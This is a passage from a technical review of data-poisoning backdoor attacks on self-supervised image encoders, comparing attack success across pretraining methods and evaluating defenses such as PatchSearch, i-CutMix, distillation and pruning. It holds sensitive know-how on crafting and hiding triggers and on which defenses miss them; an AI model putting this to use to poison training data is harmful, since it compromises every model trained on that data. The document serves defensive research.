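A dataset's owner can use this clustering to find out whether someone trained an encoder on the data. The owner adds images with a secret trigger before releasing the dataset. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it clean images and copies of them with the trigger added, then checks whether $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold. The owner needs access to the model's outputs but not its weights, and the trigger doesn't have to cause any particular error.

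The test also works on a classifier's outputs. If the classifier returns only category names, two outputs have a similarity of 1 when the names match and 0 when they don't, so $S$ is the share of matching pairs. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over nine categories other than "truck", so $S$ is about 0.11. If the trigger sends 40% of them to "truck" and the rest stay evenly spread over the nine categories, $S'$ is $0.4^2 + 9 \times (0.6/9)^2 = 0.20$. Even a fairly weak backdoor produces a measurable difference.

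On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues could detect all four attacks in the encoder's features, except for CTRL with MoCo v2. On ImageNet-100, only BLTO and Noisy Alignment worked. When the researchers fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models on two other datasets without watermarks, BLTO's signal in the classifiers' probabilities grew, from 0.17 to about 0.3 with SimCLR, while CTRL's fell from 0.31 to between 0.10 and 0.12.

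The evidence is too weak to support an accusation of misuse. Each threshold is based on 16 models, 12 of which had not seen the watermark. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarm on 12 independent models about 7% of the time. None of the 12 was trained on a clean copy of the watermarked dataset, so part of $\Delta$ could come from the dataset rather than the poisoned images. The MoCo v2 encoder in the table above has a $\Delta$ of 0.074, so the recommended threshold for BLTO on CIFAR-10, 0.10 to 0.14, would also miss it if the owner used its features.

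Some of the published numbers conflict. If Noisy Alignment sends at least 88% of images to one category, at least 77% of pairs should match, and $\Delta$ for category names should be around 0.66 or more, but the table lists −0.21 for MoCo v2. The classifiers in the watermark test may have been much less affected than those in the main comparison, or the table may contain errors. At least one entry is wrong. The table lists a $\Delta$ of −3.54 for classifier probabilities, which is impossible because the similarity of two probability vectors lies between 0 and 1.

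A dataset owner who uses BLTO or Noisy Alignment this way also releases a dataset with a working backdoor. Anyone who discovers the trigger could use it against every model trained on that dataset.

### What a comparable test would have to report

Success rates are hard to compare unless researchers report the trigger's size as a share of the image, the training image size, and every augmentation each method uses. They should also report the number of poisoned images, the share of the target category those images make up, and whether they replace clean images or are added to them.

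Success rates can range from 2% to 30% across target categories within a single study, so testing one category isn't enough. A useful test would cover at least ten categories, repeat some runs with different random seeds, and publish the individual results. It would plot the success rate throughout training and identify the checkpoint used for the headline figure. For the final classifier, it would report the number of labels, any feature scaling and the clean accuracy. It would also exclude the target category's own images from the success rate.

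Every test also needs a control that applies the same trigger to images given to an unpoisoned encoder trained the same way. Reporting $\Delta$ together with the similarity between triggered images and clean images of the target category would show whether an attack failed because the encoder never learned the trigger or because it never associated the trigger with the category.

A good first step would be to investigate the gap between the 9.3% and 50.9% success rates for MoCo v2. Researchers could train 40 encoders, covering every combination of 200 or 300 passes over the data, batches of 256 or 512 images, and the ten original pairs of category and trigger. This would take about 25 days on two consumer graphics cards at the speed Saha and colleagues reported. Varying the number of labels and the feature scaling as well would add little time, because researchers could reuse each encoder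 for every version of the probe.

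## Contrastive, non-contrastive, self-distillation and masked-image pretraining compared

If the backdoor comes from matching views, encoders trained on other tasks should resist it, and changing the matching loss should change how well the attack works. A proper test would involve training the same network on the same poisoned images with different losses, then fitting the same kind of classifier each time. Few published comparisons come close to that. Success rates also differ so much between papers that only comparisons within a single paper are of much use.

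### Methods with and without negatives

SimCLR and MoCo use negatives, which push poisoned images apart from each other. If this weakens the link between the trigger and the target category, BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives, should be easier to backdoor.

Most of the evidence comes from the patch attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, studied a version for an attacker who has a copy of an unlabeled collection but doesn't know which images belong together. The attacker runs an existing encoder $f$ on the collection and looks for a compact group of images. For each image $x$, let $P_x$ be the $M$ images with the most similar features and $N_x$ the next $M$. The score is

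$$\sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)\cdot f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

The attacker takes the image with the highest score and pastes the trigger on its group $P_x$. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the images chosen this way came from one category. The attack succeeded 74.5% of the time against SimCLR, compared with 75.0% when the attacker used the true labels to poison that category and 1.2% when the attacker poisoned images at random. The attacker can't choose the target, so Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when an image with the trigger is classified as the category predicted most often for such images.

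The table compares patch attacks on four pretraining methods. Each row comes from a single paper.

| Collection | Study | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues | – | 9.3% | 29.1% | – |
| ImageNet-100 | Tejankar and colleagues | – | 14.2% | 42.0% | – |
| ImageNet-100 | Chen, Gui and colleagues | 33.9% | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Wang and colleagues | 74.5% | 50.4% | 72.4% | – |
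| CIFAR-10 | Chen, Gui and colleagues | 69.2% | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 88.2% | 62.1% | 41.4% | – |

On ImageNet-100, BYOL was easier to backdoor than MoCo v2 in all four studies. In both CIFAR-10 rows, BYOL was the hardest to backdoor of the methods shown, but Dai and colleagues found it the easiest on that dataset in their 2026 re-evaluation.

Whether a method uses negatives doesn't predict the attack success rate well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rates for SimCLR and MoCo v2 differed by 24 to 26 points, though both use negatives. SimSiam uses none, and its rates were within two points of MoCo v2's. They also tested Barlow Twins, which has no negatives and instead trains each entry of the feature vector to agree across views without duplicating the other entries. Its success rates, 73.9% on ImageNet-100 and 44.3% on CIFAR-10, were close to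 BYOL's.

BYOL's lead on ImageNet-100 could partly be due to better features. The BYOL encoders of Tejankar and colleagues had a clean accuracy of about 66%, against 50% for MoCo v2. They also tested BYOL partway through training, which allows a fairer comparison. After 40 of 200 passes, BYOL had a clean accuracy of 43% to 44% and produced 392 false positives for the Rottweiler and 66 for the ambulance, fewer than the fully trained MoCo v2 encoders (1,094 and 103). After 60 passes, its accuracy was 53% and the counts were 3,145 and 285, about three times those of MoCo v2. MoCo v2's accuracy lies between those of the two checkpoints, so the size of BYOL's lead at equal accuracy is uncertain.

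(One of the BYOL results looks wrong. For the laptop, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 16.1%, the lowest of the ten categories, but the count is only 356 false positives. The number may be missing a digit, in which case BYOL's average would be about 48% instead of 42%.)

Some attacks weaken late in training, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Chen, Gui and colleagues suspect that uniformity causes the decline, but CorruptEncoder's success rate declined with both BYOL and MoCo v2. BYOL's loss has no explicit push away from negatives, so something else must have weakened the link there. A direct test would add such a push to BYOL's loss and vary its weight.

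### Neighbors and clusters

MSF, the variant of BYOL that also matches a view with nearest neighbors, gave fewer false positives than BYOL for seven of the ten original category-trigger pairs. Its results also varied more from pair to pair, relative to their average, than BYOL's or MoCo v2's.

The choice of neighbors might explain that spread. If the neighbor of a poisoned Rottweiler is another poisoned Rottweiler, both show the trigger, so detecting it helps the encoder match them. If the neighbor is a clean Rottweiler, the encoder can match the two more easily by ignoring the trigger, as in the one-view experiment. The encoder's own features determine the neighbors, so a small early tendency to detect or ignore the trigger could reinforce itself. Researchers could test this by counting how many neighbors of poisoned images carry the trigger as training proceeds.

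SwAV learns a set of cluster centers and trains the encoder to predict one view's cluster from the other view, while spreading each batch evenly across the clusters. Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder on SwAV, MSF, SimCLR and MoCo v2 and report high success with all of them. The composite attack therefore doesn't require a loss that compares feature vectors directly. But they didn't test BYOL, against which the improved version of CorruptEncoder later reached only 20% success, so their conclusion that the attack is "agnostic" to the pretraining method is too broad.

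### DINO and its successors

DINO's student network has to match the teacher's output for another view, so if matching views makes encoders vulnerable, DINO should be vulnerable too. Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. On ImageNet-100, their attack succeeded 55.0% of the time against DINO and 69.8% against MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo designed for vision transformers. Both rates fall within the 50% to 74% range for the four older methods.

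DINO's small crops could help the attacker. A small crop may contain little besides the colored square, while the teacher's crop contains most of the Rottweiler. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output for the Rottweiler from the square alone, much as in a composite attack. Other small crops miss the square and train the encoder to ignore it. A success rate of 55% suggests that small crops don't make DINO unusually easy to attack, at least with a small patch.

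The large encoders in use today add a loss based on hiding parts of the image. *iBOT* (2021) combines this loss with DINO's. The student sees an image with some tiles masked and learns to match the teacher's output for those tiles in the same view. (Tiles are the small squares into which a vision transformer divides an image. They are usually called patches, but that could be confused with trigger patches.) According to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2 is essentially iBOT with a larger dataset and model.

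No published work seems to test data poisoning against iBOT or DINOv2. None of the attack papers discussed so far covers DINOv3 or joint-embedding predictive models, which learn to predict the features of hidden image regions. The DINO result is a reason for concern about these encoders, but it doesn't give a success rate for them. The additional loss may or may not strengthen the attack. If the student's input includes the trigger but not the tiles around it, associating the trigger with a Rottweiler helps the student predict the missing features. If enough of the dog is visible, the trigger adds little to that prediction.

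The effect of this loss would be fairly easy to isolate. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), which isn't about poisoning, compares encoders trained with DINO's loss alone to encoders trained with the loss on masked tiles added, keeping the network, optimization settings and augmentations the same in each comparison. Training the smallest network for 300 passes over ImageNet on four H200 GPUs took 31 hours without the extra loss and 53 hours with it. ImageNet-100 is a tenth of the size, so a poisoning experiment that trained encoders with and without the extra loss for ten combinations of category and trigger would take about three and a half days on the same hardware.

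### Jigsaw puzzles and rotations

In Saha and colleagues' experiments with 1% of the labels, poisoning raised the average number of false positives only from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. The increases may be small because neither method matches views, or because both had a clean accuracy of only about 20%.

The results with more labels are better evidence of resistance. With 10% of the labels, clean accuracy rose to 35% for Jigsaw and 41% for RotNet, but the poisoned encoders produced only 46 and 32 false positives, slightly fewer than the unpoisoned ones. BYOL already showed clear signs of a backdoor for one of two categories at 44% accuracy, so weak features alone probably don't explain why Jigsaw and RotNet resist the attack.

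The results could also differ because the classifiers for Jigsaw and RotNet used features from intermediate layers, while those for MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF used the pooled features at the end of the network. In Li and colleagues' layer test, a classifier attached to an early part of a poisoned encoder barely showed the backdoor, although the full encoder had a strong one.

RotNet's poisoned encoders did react to the trigger. With 10% of the labels, they classified 26.6% of images with the trigger correctly, against 34.6% for unpoisoned encoders, but they didn't misclassify the images as the target category, Rottweiler. This makes sense because RotNet is trained to predict how far an image has been rotated. The trigger's colored cells always have the same arrangement, so their orientation shows the angle. Detecting the trigger therefore helps with the task, but linking it to Rottweilers doesn't.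 Jigsaw showed almost no such drop, with 30.5% for poisoned encoders against 31.2% for unpoisoned ones.

### Vision transformers and fine-tuning

Saha and colleagues also attacked a masked autoencoder (MAE), and the average number of false positives rose only from 13 to 82, compared with 461 for MoCo v2 and 1,442 for BYOL. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masked-image pretraining, because the MAE encoder was a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, whereas the others were ResNet-18 networks. They also fine-tuned the whole MAE network because it performed poorly with a linear probe on so few labels. They name the training task and the fine-tuning as possible reasons for the attack's weak effect.

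Vision transformers are not generally resistant to the patch attack. Tejankar and colleagues poisoned a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3 at the usual rate of 0.5%. A linear probe then produced 1,709 false positives on average, a success rate of 34.5%. The count ranged from 749 for the ambulance category to 2,582 for the lobster category. When the attacker poisoned the whole category instead of half, the average success rate rose to 51.2%.

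These results don't show that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. MoCo v3 also differs from MoCo v2 in its training method: it takes negatives from a large batch instead of a queue and adds a predictor like BYOL's. BLTO did worse against a vision transformer than against a ResNet-34, but Sun and colleagues had optimized its trigger on a ResNet-34, which gives the attack an advantage against that network.

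Fine-tuning can weaken the attack considerably. After Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the MoCo v3 encoder on 1% of the labels, false positives fell from 1,709 to 686. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their SimCLR encoders on the same tenth of the training images they had used for the linear probe. The attack's success rate fell from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100, but only from 88.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10.

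More labels usually strengthen the backdoor with a linear probe, but in fine-tuning they also give the victim more clean images with which to change the encoder. Fine-tuned MAE encoders produced 98 false positives with 1% of the labels and 40 with 10%. With 1% of the labels, stronger augmentation during fine-tuning reduced false positives from 98 to 63, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 65.7% to 63.1%.

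### Masked images

The fairest comparison between MAE and a method that matches views uses a ViT-B and full fine-tuning on 1% of the labels for both. With this setup, Tejankar and colleagues found 686 false positives for MoCo v3 and 98 for MAE, or attack success rates of 13.9% and 2.0%. MoCo v3's rate is still about seven times MAE's, so neither the transformer nor fine-tuning can fully explain MAE's resistance. They also compare MAE with a MoCo v3 encoder that has only 17 false positives, but that encoder had been through their defense.

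The comparison isn't exact. The MAE figure averages four categories and the MoCo v3 figure averages ten. This probably matters little, because MoCo v3's linear-probe average for the same four categories is 1,672, close to its overall average. Fine-tuning took 90 passes for MAE and 30 for MoCo v3, which gave MAE more time to lose the backdoor. The classifiers also differed, since MAE's averaged the network's outputs for all tiles and MoCo v3's used a single output that summarizes the image. Averaging might dilute the effect of a trigger that covers only a few tiles.

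A linear probe would remove the effect of fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) used one for MAE and for CAE, a related method that predicts a code for each hidden tile instead of its pixels. Only one of the paper's three kinds of attack poisons the unlabeled images used for pretraining. The other two assume a different attacker, who either adds falsely labeled images to the classifier's training set or modifies the weights of a finished encoder.

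For that attack, Shen and colleagues pretrained ViT-B encoders on 20 ImageNet categories and pasted one or nine copies of the trigger onto pictures of airliners. The table gives the share of trigger-bearing images that the classifier assigned to the target category, first for an unpoisoned encoder and then for a poisoned one.

| Encoder | Classifier's task | One trigger | Nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
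| MAE | CIFAR-10 | 50.2% → 53.0% | 57.0% → 98.9% |
| MAE | CIFAR-100 | 4.3% → 19.8% | 1.8% → 19.4% |
| MAE | STL-10 | 15.1% → 28.9% | 17.5% → 97.7% |
| MAE | 20 ImageNet categories | 9.9% → 21.4% | 8.1% → 61.0% |
| CAE | CIFAR-10 | 28.3% → 26.6% | 34.5% → 52.0% |
| CAE | CIFAR-100 | 6.1% → 8.6% | 9.0% → 14.1% |
| CAE | STL-10 | 11.7% → 12.5% | 12.5% → 15.7% |

Poisoning MAE with a single trigger raised the attack success rate by 3 to 15 percentage points. MAE is therefore not immune when the encoder stays frozen, but the ordinary patch attack remains weak. The success rate can be misleading without an unpoisoned baseline. On CIFAR-10, a single trigger sent 53.0% of the images to the target category, but an unpoisoned encoder already sent 50.2% there.

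Nine triggers made the attack very strong on two of MAE's four tasks, but nine squares of 50 by 50 pixels cover up to 45% of an image, and the 4.5% poisoning rate meant poisoning about 90% of the target category's images. Smaller attacks can also work. Three triggers reached a 96% success rate on CIFAR-10, as did nine triggers on STL-10 at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. But when Shen and colleagues reduced the nine squares to 30 by 30 pixels, the success rate on STL-10 fell to 25.6%, not far above the unpoisoned encoder's 17.5% with the larger triggers.

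The trigger's colors also mattered. Nine white squares did not help the attacker. One colored trigger reached 62.7% on STL-10 but 0% on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet categories, although an unpoisoned encoder assigned 57.6% of the CIFAR-10 images with that trigger to the target. The poisoned encoder may have given all images with this trigger similar features that only the STL-10 classifier counted as part of the target category. The encoder would then have learned the trigger without reliably associating it with airliners.

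Shen and colleagues suggest that one trigger fails because MAE hides 75% of the tiles and may hide the trigger with them. This is unlikely to be the main reason. A 50-pixel square touches at least 16 tiles, each 16 pixels wide. If each tile has a 75% chance of being hidden, the chance that all 16 are hidden is

$$0.75^{16} \approx 0.01$$

On average, four of the 16 remain visible. CAE is also a problem for this explanation, because it hides only 50% of the tiles but was harder to backdoor than MAE.

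MAE's training task seems a better explanation. MAE has to identify and locate a trigger to fill in its hidden parts, and it can fill in the hidden parts of an airliner from the visible ones, since some of the airliner is nearly always visible. Linking the trigger to the airliner helps only when little else reveals what the picture shows, so the loss only weakly encourages that link. A trigger that covers almost half of the image encourages it more, because less of the airliner is visible and more of the loss depends on the trigger.

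Repeating the trigger made much less difference to MoCo v3, a method that matches views. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five triggers instead of one on each poisoned image, its false positives rose only from 1,709 to 1,997.

### Training with labels on the same images

Chen, Gui and colleagues also trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the images from their patch attack, with every label correct. The attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100 and 80.9% on CIFAR-10.

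All four self-supervised methods were more vulnerable than the supervised classifier on ImageNet-100, with attack success rates of 34% to 70%, but less vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with rates of 40% to 69%. So self-supervised training doesn't always make this attack more effective, and a backdoor can form even when the training method doesn't match views.

The 80.9% is surprising because Turner and colleagues found that a trigger on correctly labeled images usually had little effect. The attacker poisoned about half of the target category in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, so that share can't explain the gap between the two datasets. Unlike a linear probe trained on clean images, the supervised classifier also saw the trigger together with the category's label, so its last layer could learn the connection even if the features of the trigger and the object remained separate.

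### Separating objective, architecture and evaluation

The comparisons below come closest to changing one factor at a time. Rates based on false positives exclude the target category's own images.

| Factor | Change | Kept the same | Success rate | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | MoCo v2 to BYOL, ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18, linear probe | 14.2% → 42.0% | Clean accuracy of 50% and 66% |
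| Objective | MoCo v2 to BYOL, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, linear probe | 67.6% → 40.1% | Clean accuracy of 82% and 89% |
| Objective | MoCo v2 to RotNet, ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18, linear probe | 9.3% → 1.3% | Layer used, and clean accuracy of 50% and 20% |
| Objective | MoCo v3 to MAE, ImageNet-100 | ViT-B, fine-tuning on 1% of labels | 13.9% → 2.0% | Categories tested, length of fine-tuning, how the classifier reads the network |
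| Architecture | ResNet-18 to ViT-B, ImageNet-100 | Patch attack, linear probe | 14.2% → 34.5% | MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 |
| Architecture | ResNet-34 to vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | BLTO trigger | 96.5% → 82.7% | Attacker optimized the trigger on a ResNet-34 |
| Evaluation | Linear probe to fine-tuning, MoCo v3 | Pretraining and poisoned images | 34.5% → 13.9% | None apparent |
| Evaluation | Linear probe to fine-tuning, SimCLR on ImageNet-100 | Pretraining, poisoned images and labeled images | 74.5% → 24.6% | None apparent |
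| Evaluation | 1% to 10% of labels, fine-tuned MAE | Pretraining and poisoned images | 2.0% → 0.8% | None apparent |

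## Finding the poisoned images and removing the backdoor

A team that trains its own encoder can search the collection for poisoned images before the final training run or change how it makes views during training. A team that gets a finished encoder from someone else usually can't do either, but it can try to repair the encoder or screen its input images.

### Searching the collection with PatchSearch

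PatchSearch, which Tejankar and colleagues published in 2023, looks for poisoned images by testing whether some part of an image acts as a trigger. The defender needs the whole image collection and enough computing power to pretrain an encoder twice, but does not need labels or any images known to be clean.

The defender first pretrains an encoder on the suspect collection and groups images with similar features into 1,000 clusters. Poisoned Rottweiler images tend to land in the same cluster because they share the colored square. The defender then uses Grad-CAM, a standard tool for highlighting the regions that most affect a network's output, to find the part of an image that put it in its cluster. Grad-CAM normally requires a classifier, so Tejankar and colleagues treat the cluster centers as categories.

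One defense gives each image a poison score by cutting out its most influential square of 60 by 60 pixels, pasting it on 1,000 other images, and counting how many of them switch to the cluster that the square came from. A trigger should make far more images switch clusters than an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear. The test images lie close to the centers of their own clusters, so they are unlikely to switch by accident.

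Only about 650 of the 127,000 images are poisoned, so the search scores just a sample. In each round, it scores two random images per cluster, ranks each cluster by its highest score, and drops the lowest quarter of the clusters, repeating until none are left. The first round scores 2,000 images and each later round scores about 75% as many as the one before, for a total of about $2{,}000/(1-0.75) = 8{,}000$ scores, or 6% of the collection.

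Tejankar and colleagues then paste the 20 highest-scoring patches onto random images and train a small classifier to distinguish these from unaltered images. They run the classifier on the whole collection, remove every image it flags, and train the final encoder on the rest.

With BYOL and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, this procedure removed 1,115 images on average, including 98% of the poisoned ones. The attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% for an encoder trained without poisoned images, and clean accuracy stayed at about 66%. When the dataset contained no poisoned images, the procedure still removed about 6,000 clean ones, which lowered the accuracy of a MoCo v3 encoder from 70.5% to 69.2%.

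PatchSearch can fail if the backdoor is weak. The trigger had too little effect on the MoCo v2 encoders for the search to work, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned the training images with a MoCo v3 encoder instead. A defender should search with a pretraining method that is easy to backdoor, even if the final encoder will be trained with another.

The defender doesn't know the trigger's size either. If the cut-out square is much too small or too large, most images get similar scores, so Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. In all four of their test cases, the defense also found the most poisoned images with this size.

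PatchSearch needs a trigger that fits inside a square and still works when that square is cut out and pasted into other images. Tejankar and colleagues limit their claims to patches smaller than the objects in the photographs. CTRL and BLTO spread a faint pattern over the whole image, so a 60-by-60-pixel square would contain only 7% of it. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment normally use an ordinary patch, so PatchSearch might find their poisoned images, although both attacks place the patch in a composite image.

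### Why the poisoned images do not form a separate cluster

Many defenses for supervised learning assume that poisoned images stand out from clean ones during training or in feature space. Li and colleagues (2023, published at USENIX Security 2024) tested several of these defenses on CIFAR-10 against a frequency trigger like CTRL's.

Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the images whose training loss falls fastest. When it flagged 1% of the images, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned ones in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, barely better than picking images at random. It does worse in contrastive training because the loss on poisoned images doesn't fall unusually fast there.

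Activation clustering and SCAn both need labels. Activation clustering splits each category's features into two groups and flags the category that splits most cleanly. In the contrastive test, some untouched categories split more cleanly than the target category. SCAn, which also needs a small set of clean images, looks for a category that seems to be a mixture of two populations. With 1% of clean images wrongly flagged, it found 66.5% of the poisoned images in supervised training and 28.0% in contrastive training.

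These methods fail because the features of poisoned and clean images are entangled. Supervised training can leave a gap between the features of poisoned and clean Rottweilers, but an attack without labels works only if they overlap. Detectors that look for a gap therefore tend to do worse as the attack becomes more effective.

Fine-pruning has the same problem. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses separate neurons. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor in the supervised model. In contrastive encoders, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost no neurons were left.

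Entanglement doesn't explain every failure, though. Against a patch trigger, SCAn found 63.3% of the poisoned images in contrastive training, not far below the 71.8% it found in supervised training. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes other images into a category, and reports a backdoor when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The frequency trigger scored 0.72 in contrastive training and 1.47 in supervised training, so Neural Cleanse missed it in both. A defense that searches for small patterns can miss a trigger that covers the whole image, whether or not the features are entangled.

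Li and colleagues also found that images with the trigger overlap with the target category but lie much closer to one another than the images of any clean category. A defender can therefore still filter the collection by looking for unusually dense groups instead of separate ones. This requires the collection and an encoder trained on it, but no labels.

They tested this on SimCLR with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds groups of at least a chosen number of close neighbors. They removed the densest groups and trained a new encoder on the rest.

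| Poisoning rate | Minimum group size | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned images. In the last row, it missed about 55 of 2,500, and the attack still succeeded in most cases. The smaller group size works better but discards a tenth of the clean images, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which setting is right. OPTICS, a related method that depends less on such settings, removed 99.6% of the poisoned images and no clean ones at a poisoning rate of 1%. It took an hour and a half on CIFAR-10, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

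Density might also reveal BLTO's poisoned images, which stay closer together than those of the patch attack or CTRL, but this would need a separate test.

### Changing the views during training

A defender who controls the training can make the backdoor harder to learn without finding any poisoned images. The augmentation i-CutMix pastes a random piece of another photograph onto a view and trains the encoder to match the result to both photographs, in proportion to the area each one covers. It needs no labels, clean data or second training run. Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch against the patch attack.

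| Encoder | Poisoning rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

i-CutMix is less thorough than PatchSearch, but it also improves the encoder. Clean accuracy rose by about five points for MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 and by half a point for BYOL. I would use it by default, even with no reason to suspect an attack.

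Tejankar and colleagues think that i-CutMix works because any small region may come from an unrelated photograph, so the encoder can no longer rely on just one. Their experiments with the Rottweiler and MoCo v3 support this. Ordinary i-CutMix reduced false positives from 1,412 to 268, but there were still 1,333 when black rectangles were pasted instead and 1,480 with random noise. Evidently, the pasted piece has to contain something that the encoder could mistake for useful content, and covering part of the image is not enough. i-CutMix may be less effective against a trigger spread across the whole image, because such a trigger doesn't depend on one small region.

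Using larger crops works against composite images. In the Noisy Alignment experiments, Chen, Gui and colleagues required every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, which reduced the attack success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%. This works because each of the two pictures fills half of the composite, so a crop that large must include at least 60% of each picture and can't show only the Rottweiler or only the teapot with the trigger.

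Clean accuracy fell sharply, from 66.1% to 42.9%. Without random cropping at all, the attack's success rate was 0.9% and clean accuracy was only 36.1%. Accuracy drops because these encoders learn in large part by matching different small parts of a photograph.

Localized cropping is a milder change. The defender still takes two small crops of each image, but from neighboring regions. When Zhang and colleagues tested this against their own CorruptEncoder attack, it cut the success rate to about 1%, but again made the encoder somewhat worse.

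Neither change is likely to stop the original patch attack, which doesn't depend on separating the trigger from the dog. Larger crops could help the attack, because both views would contain the colored square more often.

### Repairing a finished encoder

Distillation replaces a suspect encoder, the teacher, with a new one, the student. The defender trains the student on trusted images to reproduce how similar the teacher's outputs are for different images. Because none of these images contains the trigger, the student isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to it. The defender needs the teacher's outputs and a supply of clean images, but no labels.

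Saha and colleagues proposed this defense together with the patch attack. Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch for MoCo v2 at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Defense | Clean images needed, as a share of the training set | Clean accuracy | False positives on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
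| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | 0% | 49.4% | 50 |
| Encoder trained only on clean images | 100% | 49.9% | 23 |

Distillation removes the backdoor even with few clean images, but the student then has too little data to become a good encoder. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images, and someone would have to make sure that none is poisoned. Checking that many images might be feasible for a large web collection, but they would be a far smaller share of the training data. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that distillation also reduced the success rate of Noisy Alignment to below 1%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

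BLTO is the exception. Its success rate is still 81% after distillation, as one would expect if its trigger also works on encoders trained only on clean data.

Pruning can work too if the defender chooses the neurons differently. Li and colleagues tried a method that uses only the encoder's weights. For each channel (a group of neurons that detects the same pattern across the image), it calculates an upper limit on how strongly the channel can amplify a change in its input. It then removes channels whose limit is more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's average.

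With $u = 2.4$, the frequency trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.3%, not far above chance, and clean accuracy was 80.4%. The setting has to be fairly exact, since only values between 2.2 and 3.0 worked for the contrastive encoder, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for a supervised network. Li and colleagues choose $u$ at the point where accuracy starts to fall sharply, so the defender needs labeled test images as well as the weights. In the case where the density filter had left about 100 poisoned images in the collection, pruning lowered the success rate from 43.8% to 12.6%.

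Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, repair an encoder with clean images amounting to 5% of its training set. The defender also needs the weights and the original training procedure. The method, called TSC, uses the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The defender makes a reordered copy $\theta_B$ of the suspect encoder $\theta_A$ that is as different from it as possible, and connects the two by a curve of networks:

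$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_M + t^2\,\theta_B$$

The networks at both ends of the curve have the backdoor. The defender trains the middle weights $\theta_M$ so that networks along the curve do well on clean images. Nothing in this training preserves the reaction to the trigger, so a network partway along the curve tends to lose it. It also loses some accuracy. To recover the accuracy, the defender reorders the new network's neurons to match $\theta_A$, trains a second curve between the two, and picks a network from it.

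After two rounds, Peng and colleagues reduced the success rate of a backdoor in a SimCLR encoder from about 99% to 4.4% for everyday objects, 1.7% for traffic signs and 10.3% for house numbers. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on everyday objects and 3.6 points on traffic signs, and rose by one point on house numbers. The backdoor came from BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker controls the training, so these figures are only indirect evidence about poisoned data.

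### Detecting backdoored encoders and images with the trigger

A user who only wants to know whether an encoder is safe can check it with SSL-Cleanse or DECREE, which need the encoder's weights and some sample images but not the training collection. SSL-Cleanse groups the encoder's features into clusters. For each cluster, it searches for a small pattern that moves other images into that cluster. DECREE searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar features for unrelated images.

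DeDe checks individual images instead. It trains a second network, a decoder, to rebuild an image from the suspect encoder's features and a partly hidden copy of the image. If the encoder gives a teapot with the trigger features like those of a Rottweiler, the rebuilt image should differ from the original.

Chen, Gui and colleagues tested all three methods. On CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse detected an encoder altered by BadEncoder but missed the patch attack and Noisy Alignment. The table gives results for the other two methods as AUC, the probability that a random image with the trigger gets a more suspicious score than a random clean image (0.5 is chance).

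| Detector | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Patch | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DECREE | Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DECREE | BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| DeDe | Patch | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeDe | Noisy Alignment | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeDe | BadEncoder | 0.93 | 0.67 |

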